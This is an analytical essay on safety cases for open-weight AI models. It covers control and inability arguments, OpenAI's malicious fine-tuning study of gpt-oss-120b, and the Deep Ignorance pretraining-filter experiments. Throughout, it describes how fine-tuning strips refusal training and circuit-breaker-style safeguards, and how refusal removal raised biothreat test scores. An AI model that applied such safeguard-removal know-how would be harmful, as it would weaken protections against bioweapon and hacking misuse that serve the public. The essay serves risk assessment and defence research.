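# Safety cases for open-weight AI models after the developer loses control

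## Safety cases and what changes when model weights are published

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator or another evaluator decides whether to accept it. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and healthcare, the car industry and high-rise building safety later took it up. In recent years researchers have tried to write safety cases for the most capable AI models, usually assuming that the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can monitor it, repair it or switch it off. Some developers instead publish the model for anyone to download, after which nobody can monitor, repair or switch off every copy.

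### The parts of a safety case

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on applying the method to AI, uses car brakes to explain how engineers guard against rare failures. The same example can illustrate the parts of a safety case. The manufacturer's claim is that a broken part will not leave the driver unable to stop. A brake cable may snap so rarely that none snaps in testing, but with enough cars on the road one eventually will. The argument therefore relies on redundancy: each wheel has its own brake, and the car can still stop unless all four fail at once. The evidence is the test results for the cables and brakes. The assumptions include that the brakes fail independently and that owners replace worn parts. The operating context is ordinary driving, so a racing team would need a new case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term "defeaters"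 for reasons the evidence may not support the claim. For example, road salt might corrode all four cables together. If the manufacturer discovered this after selling the cars, it could still recall them.

A safety case must make a claim about an outcome. Under the scheme in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer must explain why its results make the system safe enough, not just show that it followed a standard or ran the best available tests. Clymer and colleagues define "safe enough" as a probability below some threshold, such as 0.1 per cent, that the system causes a catastrophe during a stated period, the deployment window. A developer who wants a longer window must undergo a new assessment. Clymer and colleagues also want outside experts to write an opposing "risk case", because people who write safety cases sometimes leave out a hazard and the evaluators may not notice. The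 same concern came up in the inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model computes its output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without paying for that training. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. It costs much less and shifts the weights towards a new behaviour, such as legal drafting or fluency in a minority language.

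Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a nerve agent. This behavior is encoded in the weights, and more fine-tuning can remove it. Guardrails are filters and monitors that run on the provider's servers and screen what users type and what the model returns, so they are not part of the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but the user can leave it switched off.

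Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer keeps the training data and code. The weights are what matter for safety, and they are easy to alter. The UK AI Security Institute, which advises the British government on these risks, says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that current protective fine-tuning can be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples. Many people have removed such protections. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, the main public library of model weights.

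The developer also cannot take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers, and was able to reverse the update. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026), but a determined person will find the file elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

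The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. It can look for abuse of similar models that it hosts, or track altered versions that people post publicly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends both but acknowledges that most of the monitoring gap remains.

### Four arguments, and the premise each one loses

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), in jail (control), or honest (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm says it is safe (deference). They expect developers to move through these arguments in order as models grow more capable.

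In a control argument, the developer concedes that the model could do harm but argues that the restrictions around it prevent this. Clymer and colleagues list secure weights as a prerequisite, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without the restrictions. The developer no longer meets this prerequisite once it publishes the weights.

Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's ability to shut it down, as well as the filters. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer who shuts everything down after catching one serious attempt at catastrophe. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and the developer catches it with probability *c*, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is *s*/(*s* + *c*). If *s* is one in a thousand and *c* is one in ten, that chance is about 1 per cent, however many people try. Without the developer, nothing ends the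 series of attempts, and the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For a thousand attempts, that is 63 per cent. Clymer and colleagues discuss a formula of this second form and reject it, partly because a developer reacts to the failures it sees. That objection does not apply to published weights, because the police may stop one attacker but nobody can withdraw the model from the next. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which understates the risk because attackers learn from failure.

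In a trustworthiness argument, the developer argues that the model reliably behaves as intended even when it has the chance to cause harm. This argument also requires secure weights, and the good behaviour must last through the deployment window. Once the weights are published, a stranger can deliberately remove this behaviour by fine-tuning the model on a few dozen examples. Users can also weaken it by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless work, and standard tests often missed the change. Engineers' usual remedies for rare failures, such as having several models check one another or widening access in stages while watching the error rate, need someone to run the whole system. A trustworthiness argument can still cover unaltered copies, which is useful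 because many users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards, but it gives no reassurance about the few who have both.

Deference is unusual because the developer relies on a separate AI advisor whose judgements about the safety of other systems have proved credible. The advisor can stay on a secure server, so publishing a different model does not compromise it. However, its judgement would have to cover every version of the published model that strangers might make, indefinitely. The only possible grounds for that judgement would be the model's weakness or the strength of defences elsewhere, so the developer would be making one of those arguments indirectly.

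That leaves inability, the claim that the model cannot give enough help to cause the harm even when someone tries to make it do so. This argument survives best because Clymer and colleagues designed it for a model without restrictions, and they name open-sourcing as the example. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. It devises safe stand-in tasks that the model would have to manage if any of those ways were to work. It fine-tunes the model on those tasks and shows that the model still fails. The developer must then defend three further premises:

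- fine-tuning would have brought the ability out if it were there;
- the ability will not appear later, as people modify the model;
- the red team is about as good at this as real attackers.

All three are harder to defend after publication, especially the last two. Attackers may fine-tune on better data or build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. For a hosted model, Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer either keep monitoring the model and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, or show a safety margin so wide that later improvements will not cross it. Withdrawal requires secure weights, so only the margin is left once the weights are published. It must be wider than a hosted model's because the model stays available indefinitely and the developer cannot rely on reassessing it in a year. Developers can estimate the margin by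 testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and seeing how difficult a version it can complete. They can also train a copy for harm themselves and measure the result, a test known as malicious fine-tuning. As of July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards.

Even a well-run inability argument will fail once models become capable enough. Clymer and colleagues rate such arguments strong as evidence but weak in scalability, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) reaches the same view about manipulation and concludes that developers of sufficiently advanced systems will have to argue from trustworthiness instead. A developer who publishes weights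 cannot do this and has to depend on inability, the argument that fails soonest as models improve.

Developers have therefore added two arguments that lie outside the four. The first is that the marginal risk is small because people can already do as much with existing models and other tools. The second is that external defences, such as software patching or the screening of DNA orders, will stop the harm at a later stage. Both depend on facts that can change after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

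### Whether any argument can be enough

Some researchers oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) divides systems into tiers and rules out open weights for the top one. It argues that once others can retrain a model, compress it to run cheaply, build it into an autonomous agent and pass it on without the developer's knowledge, the safety of the original matters less than "whether the downstream ecosystem can still be controlled at all". Özcan and colleagues would permit release only on credible evidence that the risks are manageable, and they do not count the absence of a catastrophe to date as such evidence. AISI accepts that no current technique gives a hard guarantee and lists withholding the weights among the strong defences.

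The case for openness starts with the concern that only a few would otherwise control the technology. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a broadcaster in New Zealand building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and with East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance. For most governments, downloading a model is the only realistic way to have one they control. Open weights also help safety research. For example, DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let outside researchers study the internals of a near-frontier system.

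It is harder to tell whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of such releases, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang does. One incident does not settle the question, and how quickly the slowest defenders can adapt seems a better guide to how much damage a release could do.

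Closed models also have weaknesses. Thieves could take the weights, and Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers, though they knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025. A control argument for a closed model therefore assumes that the weights will stay secure, which may turn out to be false, and a thief would get the most capable model of all. Gomes also points out that researchers removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. This is a real weakness, but a provider can screen fine-tuning jobs, close an account or end the service, so the example is a better argument for policing closed models more effectively than for publishing weights. Gomes warns more broadly that restriction drives users to smuggled chips, foreign suppliers and unsupervised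 tools. The evidence comes mainly from export controls on hardware and a survey of cybersecurity leaders about employees' use of prohibited AI tools, so it bears only indirectly on a decision to withhold one dangerous model.

The two camps disagree mostly about models near the frontier. The tiered proposal would keep open weights for every model below the top tier, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous. It is therefore important to know how close open models are to the frontier.

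### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind publicly available closed models on a broad index of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

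Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the measure used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. On hacking skills, AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The two estimates come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened again. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. This is probably because developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. If so, the shorter estimates understate the lag. All these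 figures also leave out any stronger models that the closed laboratories have not released.

Even the longest of these lags is under a year, so trailing the frontier is no longer in itself evidence of inability. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues record, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies could no longer argue inability, but they could argue control instead. The best open-weight models of late 2026 match closed models newer than those, at least in general ability. A general score does not establish skill in biology, and a developer may have kept the relevant knowledge out of training, but a developer who claims inability now has to test for it.

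## OpenAI's gpt-oss: measuring what a well-funded attacker could add

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models and with human experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this malicious fine-tuning. The paper does not use the language of safety cases, but it has a claim, evidence and stated assumptions, so it can be judged as an inability argument.

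### Why refusal rates are weak evidence

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, and a determined attacker will use a modified one. In their tests, gpt-oss-120b as released scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to stop refusing, it used knowledge it already had to score about 62 per cent, compared with their rough estimate of 20 per cent for human experts.

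Refusal tests are still useful to a company choosing a model for a public chatbot. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals on dangerous biology questions, covers 52 models and ranks gpt-oss-120b first among the open-weight ones at 47.1 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1. That difference need not matter to someone planning an attack, because OpenAI brought the refusal rate of gpt-oss-120b close to zero with little loss of general ability. The gap in dangerous capability between safeguarded and modified versions of a model also widens with size, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which compares Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from half a billion to 405 billion parameters.

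### The claim and the assumed attacker

OpenAI's overall claim was that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) poses the two supporting sub-claims as questions. The absolute question is whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. The relative question is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

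"High" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain. Wallace and colleagues provide evidence on both questions but leave the final judgement to a wider process that also takes threat models and safeguards into account.

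An inability claim holds only up to some attacker budget, and the budget assumed here is large. The assumed attacker has strong training infrastructure, machine learning expertise, the ability to collect specialist data, and computing time worth seven figures in US dollars. The attacker is also assumed to be unable to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because the test would have little point if the attacker didn't need OpenAI's model.

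Money alone does not justify the assumption, however. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi estimates that this would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million at cloud prices, which is also a seven-figure sum. The assumed attacker must therefore lack the data and the know-how, which thezvi considers the main obstacle to building such a model. Both become easier to obtain as developers publish more about their methods.

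Wallace and colleagues simulated two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. Anti-refusal training aims to make the model comply with any request while keeping its abilities. Domain-specific training aims to make the model more capable in a dangerous field. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser better and gave it more practice on specialist material, and for hacking, they had it practice on security exercises. They point out that domain-specific training can also be innocent, for instance when someone trains a model for ordinary science or security work. They used OpenAI's in-house training system, which is better than most attackers could get, and they have not released the altered models.

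### Biology: strong on knowledge, weak on laboratory errors

The main biology results come from four tests. One is the set of long-form threat questions. A multiple-choice test covers tacit knowledge, meaning things known mainly to people who have done the work. ProtocolQA asks the model to find and fix errors in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for this study, does the same with 52 unpublished procedures that PhD scientists wrote from their own laboratory work. Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an online summary of the study, transcribes these scores from its charts:

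| Test (per cent) | gpt-oss-120b as released | Refusals removed | Fully fine-tuned, with browsing | Best rival open model | o3 | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 39.2 | 54 |
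| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The main point of comparison is OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had already judged to be below High. The researchers used a version without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model. The fine-tuned gpt-oss trails o3 by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. On tacit knowledge the two models nearly tie, and the sources disagree about which is ahead. Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher, whereas Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts it 1.2 points behind, as does the table. The model card also ranks o3 first.

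Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The extra biology training added another 0.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the test. Having the model answer many times and taking the most common answer did not help. The case for inability in biology therefore depends only on the model being poor at working out why an experiment had failed, even after the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

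SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. According to Wallace and colleagues, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. If Paper Notes has transcribed the charts correctly, that lead holds on only three of the four tests. On the fourth, virology troubleshooting, the fully fine-tuned model scored 36.4 per cent and the DeepSeek model 44.8, which cuts the average lead to about one point. The gpt-oss version with only its refusals removed scored 42.2 on the same test, so the additional training seems to have made the model worse at virology. An attacker could use whichever version works best, so a worst-case estimate should take the best score on each test.

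OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material before training and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. To see whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models performed about equally well in biology. The researchers conclude that the reduction brought no easy gain in safety, and suggest that attackers may not gain much by restoring the data. The evidence for the second claim is thin, because they did not test it and concede elsewhere that restoring the filtered documents could raise the scores. The first claim applies only to this reduction. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that other teams have had much more success with filtering, and that developers disclose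 too little about how much they remove for anyone to say exactly why.

### Hacking: little gain from the extra training

For hacking, the researchers used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 of these and tested it on a separate set at professional level. A model passed an exercise if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. The researchers also tested models on five simulated computer networks, where the model had to carry out a whole attack. No model, including o3, completed any of them unaided.

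The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so refusals did not limit its performance. It also had a browser but did not try to use it in 74 per cent of cases. Other ways of drawing out more ability, such as training on a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four points.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt and *m* = *k*ᵅ. The exponent α accounts for repeated attempts often failing for the same reason, so each new attempt adds less than the last. By this formula, the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three-quarters of the professional set. They argue that so many failures would deter someone who wants to stay hidden while attacking a live system, but acknowledge that they wouldn't deter someone searching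 a private copy of open-source software for flaws.

### Weak points in the inference

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model. They tested three rival open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without fine-tuning, using prompts designed to get around refusals. They explain that they lacked the capacity to do more, and that the omission makes their comparison cautious, because the same training would probably have raised the rivals' scores and made gpt-oss look less like an advance. This reasoning is right for the relative sub-claim, but it doesn't support the absolute one, and a fine-tuned rival might have been more dangerous than anyone had measured.

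The relative sub-claim has other problems. It depended on timing, because SecureBio had compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's model, but OpenAI's conclusion also relied on Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out during the tests. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin even before fine-tuning. gpt-oss-120b also runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, whereas Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and needs far more hardware. thezvi suspects that OpenAI justified releasing a smaller, cheaper and more effective model by saying it was only slightly better, and that other developers can do the same. Wallace and colleagues accept that their scores leave out ease of use, and warn that a series of small advances could bring open models to High.

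The tests are also proxies, and most use harmless questions. High capability in biology refers to what a novice could achieve with the model's help, while the tests measure what the model can write by itself. A novice might be unable to follow a correct answer, or might succeed with a mediocre model by combining it with other sources. A more direct method is a human uplift trial, where people attempt a task with and without the model, but Wallace and colleagues report none.

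They defend the proxies as measures of key bottlenecks. If a model cannot do something that an attack requires, a high score elsewhere will not make up for it, so a low score is more informative than a high one. This reasoning is sound if the step is necessary and the score is close to the most the model could achieve. One outside reviewer doubted the first condition and recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal. On the second condition, OpenAI describes the hacking results as probable lower bounds, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says the same of standard tests in general. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons they might have fallen short of the maximum, including small training sets, simple tools and training data that contained no real, previously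 unknown software flaws.

Whether a model is "worse than an expert" depends on the expert baseline. On the tacit-knowledge test, the 80 per cent baseline is the score of the experts' most common answers taken together. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent, and every model tested did better than that. OpenAI used the 80th percentile as its baseline on TroubleshootingBench. If it had done the same on the tacit-knowledge test, the fine-tuned model would have counted as better than the expert.

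OpenAI did not try to maximise the model's ability to speed up AI research, the third risk its framework tracks. Wallace and colleagues argue that gpt-oss was far from High in this area and that modest extra training was unlikely to change that, partly because the original training had already included many software and research tasks. OpenAI tested the released model and the version without refusals on such tasks, and o3 and o4-mini did better overall. The omission is therefore reasonable for this model, but a stronger one would need new evidence. The study also leaves out indirect harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques close to those it used for o3.

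The weakest step in the argument is from "below o3" to "below High". METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests but ProtocolQA. Less than three weeks before gpt-oss came out, OpenAI had published its safety report on ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology. The threshold therefore lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI has not published where. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can see how far gpt-oss fell below o3, but they cannot calculate the safety margin without knowing how far o3 was below the threshold.

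METR reviewed the study under a non-disclosure agreement and could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days. It did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights without paying for the retraining, so one attacker's budget may be the wrong limit for a model that others keep improving. The review still changed the study. METR classed five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth, on clear criteria for High, as partly addressed. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers.

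### What has happened since

gpt-oss-120b is now downloaded more than three million times a month, but download counts do not show what people do with it. In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, two fine-tuned versions that sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI ran no new worst-case study because it had added no biology or hacking data and judged that the earlier results still applied. This reasoning is fair if the original margin was real, but any error in the first study now affects the later models too.

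Critics at the time were fairly positive about the testing. The main objection from thezvi was that rival laboratories could learn from the model's outputs and catch up faster, which was outside the study's scope. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the release would make the world safer on balance, but put the chance that people would later judge the model to have been High at about 25 per cent. A wrong classification would be far less serious than a catastrophe, but one in four is a high chance of error for a claim that OpenAI cannot act on if it turns out to be false. When Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) presented the study at ICLR, a machine learning conference, the last sentence of the abstract no longer said that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. It said instead that they had led the researchers to believe the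 net new harm was limited.

The hacking result is probably the most out of date. Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw were general ones, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches. Better scaffolding can correct some of these faults without changing the weights. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model built for security work, reports that the strongest models now solve more than 80 per cent of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that OpenAI had used to decide when to stop training. Specialist training raised the CT0 model's own score on hacking subtasks from 7.6 to 21.1 per cent. Such training barely improved gpt-oss, perhaps because it had already had so much practice as an agent, so the CT0 result does not show that gpt-oss would gain as much.

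Newer models have also improved at biology. Every model in *ABC-Bench* (2026) beat the median human participant on three computer-based laboratory tasks, which included designing DNA fragments and programming a liquid-handling robot. These results suggest that an attacker in 2026 could use a newer model for the steps at which gpt-oss fails, but they do not show that gpt-oss can do the same tasks.

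If OpenAI repeated the study on gpt-oss-120b today, the relative sub-claim would pass more easily than in 2025 because stronger open models are now available. The absolute sub-claim would be harder to defend, at least for hacking, and scoring below o3 would no longer be an adequate test. OpenAI's 2025 argument would probably fail at the first step for a new model near the open-weight frontier, which is unlikely to score below o3. Closed developers face the same difficulty. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and it warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be impossible with current methods.

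Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

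## Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also limit what an attacker can get from a published model by keeping dangerous material out of its training. A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes text on a dangerous subject from that collection beforehand. OpenAI did some of this for gpt-oss and found no clear gain in safety. More thorough filtering has worked better in biology. Moonshot tried something similar for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model of late 2026, and the effect was modest.

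### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

Training a model to refuse a question usually leaves the knowledge needed to answer it in place. gpt-oss-120b still had that knowledge after OpenAI trained it to stop refusing. That training only has to change one general habit, which helps explain why a few dozen examples can be enough. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities without removing them. Methods that try to erase knowledge after pretraining seem to have the same weakness, since attackers can generally undo them within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights.

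If the model never learned the facts, an attacker has no hidden ability to uncover. The attacker must find suitable texts and train the model on them until it learns their contents, and learning one fact about a virus does not teach it the others. The work required should therefore increase with the amount of missing knowledge. A filtered model still needs less training than one built from scratch, because it already understands general biology and can follow a scientific paper. Only experiments can show how much less.

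### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at AISI and at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion came from a public collection of web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material. They trained one model on the unfiltered data as a baseline. They trained the others on filtered versions, topped up so that every model had the same amount of training data.

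The researchers did not work with real weapons information. They filtered for "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that are related to weapons work but harmless enough to appear in a public test. The filter had two stages:

- **Key terms.** Another language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects. Any text with fewer than two of the terms stayed in, which cleared more than 90 per cent of documents with a cheap search.
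- **Classifier.** A small model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the remaining texts and estimated whether each one really contained the unwanted knowledge. This stage can rescue, say, a school textbook that mentions pathogens.

The strictest version did not use the classifier and removed every document containing two or more of the terms, which was about 8 per cent of the main collection and 9 per cent of the final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage only and removed about 5 per cent of the documents there.

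Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The bigger drawback is that the developer must decide before pretraining what to remove. A developer who later finds a gap in the filter has to repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of the work, or publish a model trained on the material the filter missed.

### What the filtered models knew, and how long they resisted

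O'Brien and colleagues measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test with four options per question. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so they used two stricter versions. The first drops the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the researchers never show the model the options together, and they check which answer it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models scored clearly below the baseline on the first version and no better than chance on the second.

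The filtered models did about as well as the baseline on general-knowledge tests covering 53 non-biology subjects and school and college biology, and on tests of reading and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

However, the baseline model had little of this knowledge to begin with. To save money, the researchers stopped training once it reached 50 per cent on the original test, only four points better than always choosing the longest answer. A frontier model would normally learn much more of this knowledge, and if it were left out of training, the model would probably have more ways to work it out from what remained.

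The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents, in two passes totalling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which stood in for harmless adaptation, did not restore the knowledge either. The Wikipedia result is useful for a safety case because most people who modify a model mean no harm. It would not cover METR's biology start-up, which might retrain the model on the material the filter removed.

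O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in chip time. They also say that recovering the lost performance takes 10,000 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report only that their models resisted the attack for that long. Either way, the tested attacker's budget was tiny compared with the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. An inability claim based on this experiment would have to state the smaller budget, which few developers would consider adequate.

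O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they argue that assembling genuinely dangerous material would take rarer expertise. That is plausible, but they admit that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset affects the result. Their own attack is also weak evidence about this obstacle, because they already had the data. The filter's key terms and the attacker's training texts came from the same documents, so the filter targeted exactly the right subjects, whereas in practice a developer has to guess which subjects an attacker will care about.

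They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information about biological threats to the final stage of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts under attack, but it often raised their test scores before any attack. The researchers suspect that the invented texts familiarised the models with the subject and helped them guess.

### Information supplied in the prompt

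Filtering the training data cannot stop a user from giving the model the missing information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that another model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. In the "closed-book" version, the tested models saw only the question. In the "open-book" version, they also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the baseline. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the abstract to answer. No tested combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

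O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the weakness may matter little, since anyone who can find a paper can also read it. This is true of the questions in their test, which they designed to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract. The argument is less convincing for someone who needs a model to combine many papers or explain why an experiment failed, neither of which the open-book test measured. A filtered model might do badly at such work because it lacks the background, or it might learn enough from the papers.

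Newer models make the question more pressing. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model can process up to a million tokens of text at once, enough for dozens of research papers, and many models can now search the web. The developer of a hosted model could switch off web search or block certain documents. A claim that a model is harmless without the relevant documents depends on keeping those documents from it, which nobody can enforce once the model is published.

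### Whether the protection grows with the model

The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* still seem to be the largest on which anyone has published a full test of this kind. The 2026 studies used smaller models, and their results differ on how hard it is to undo filtering.

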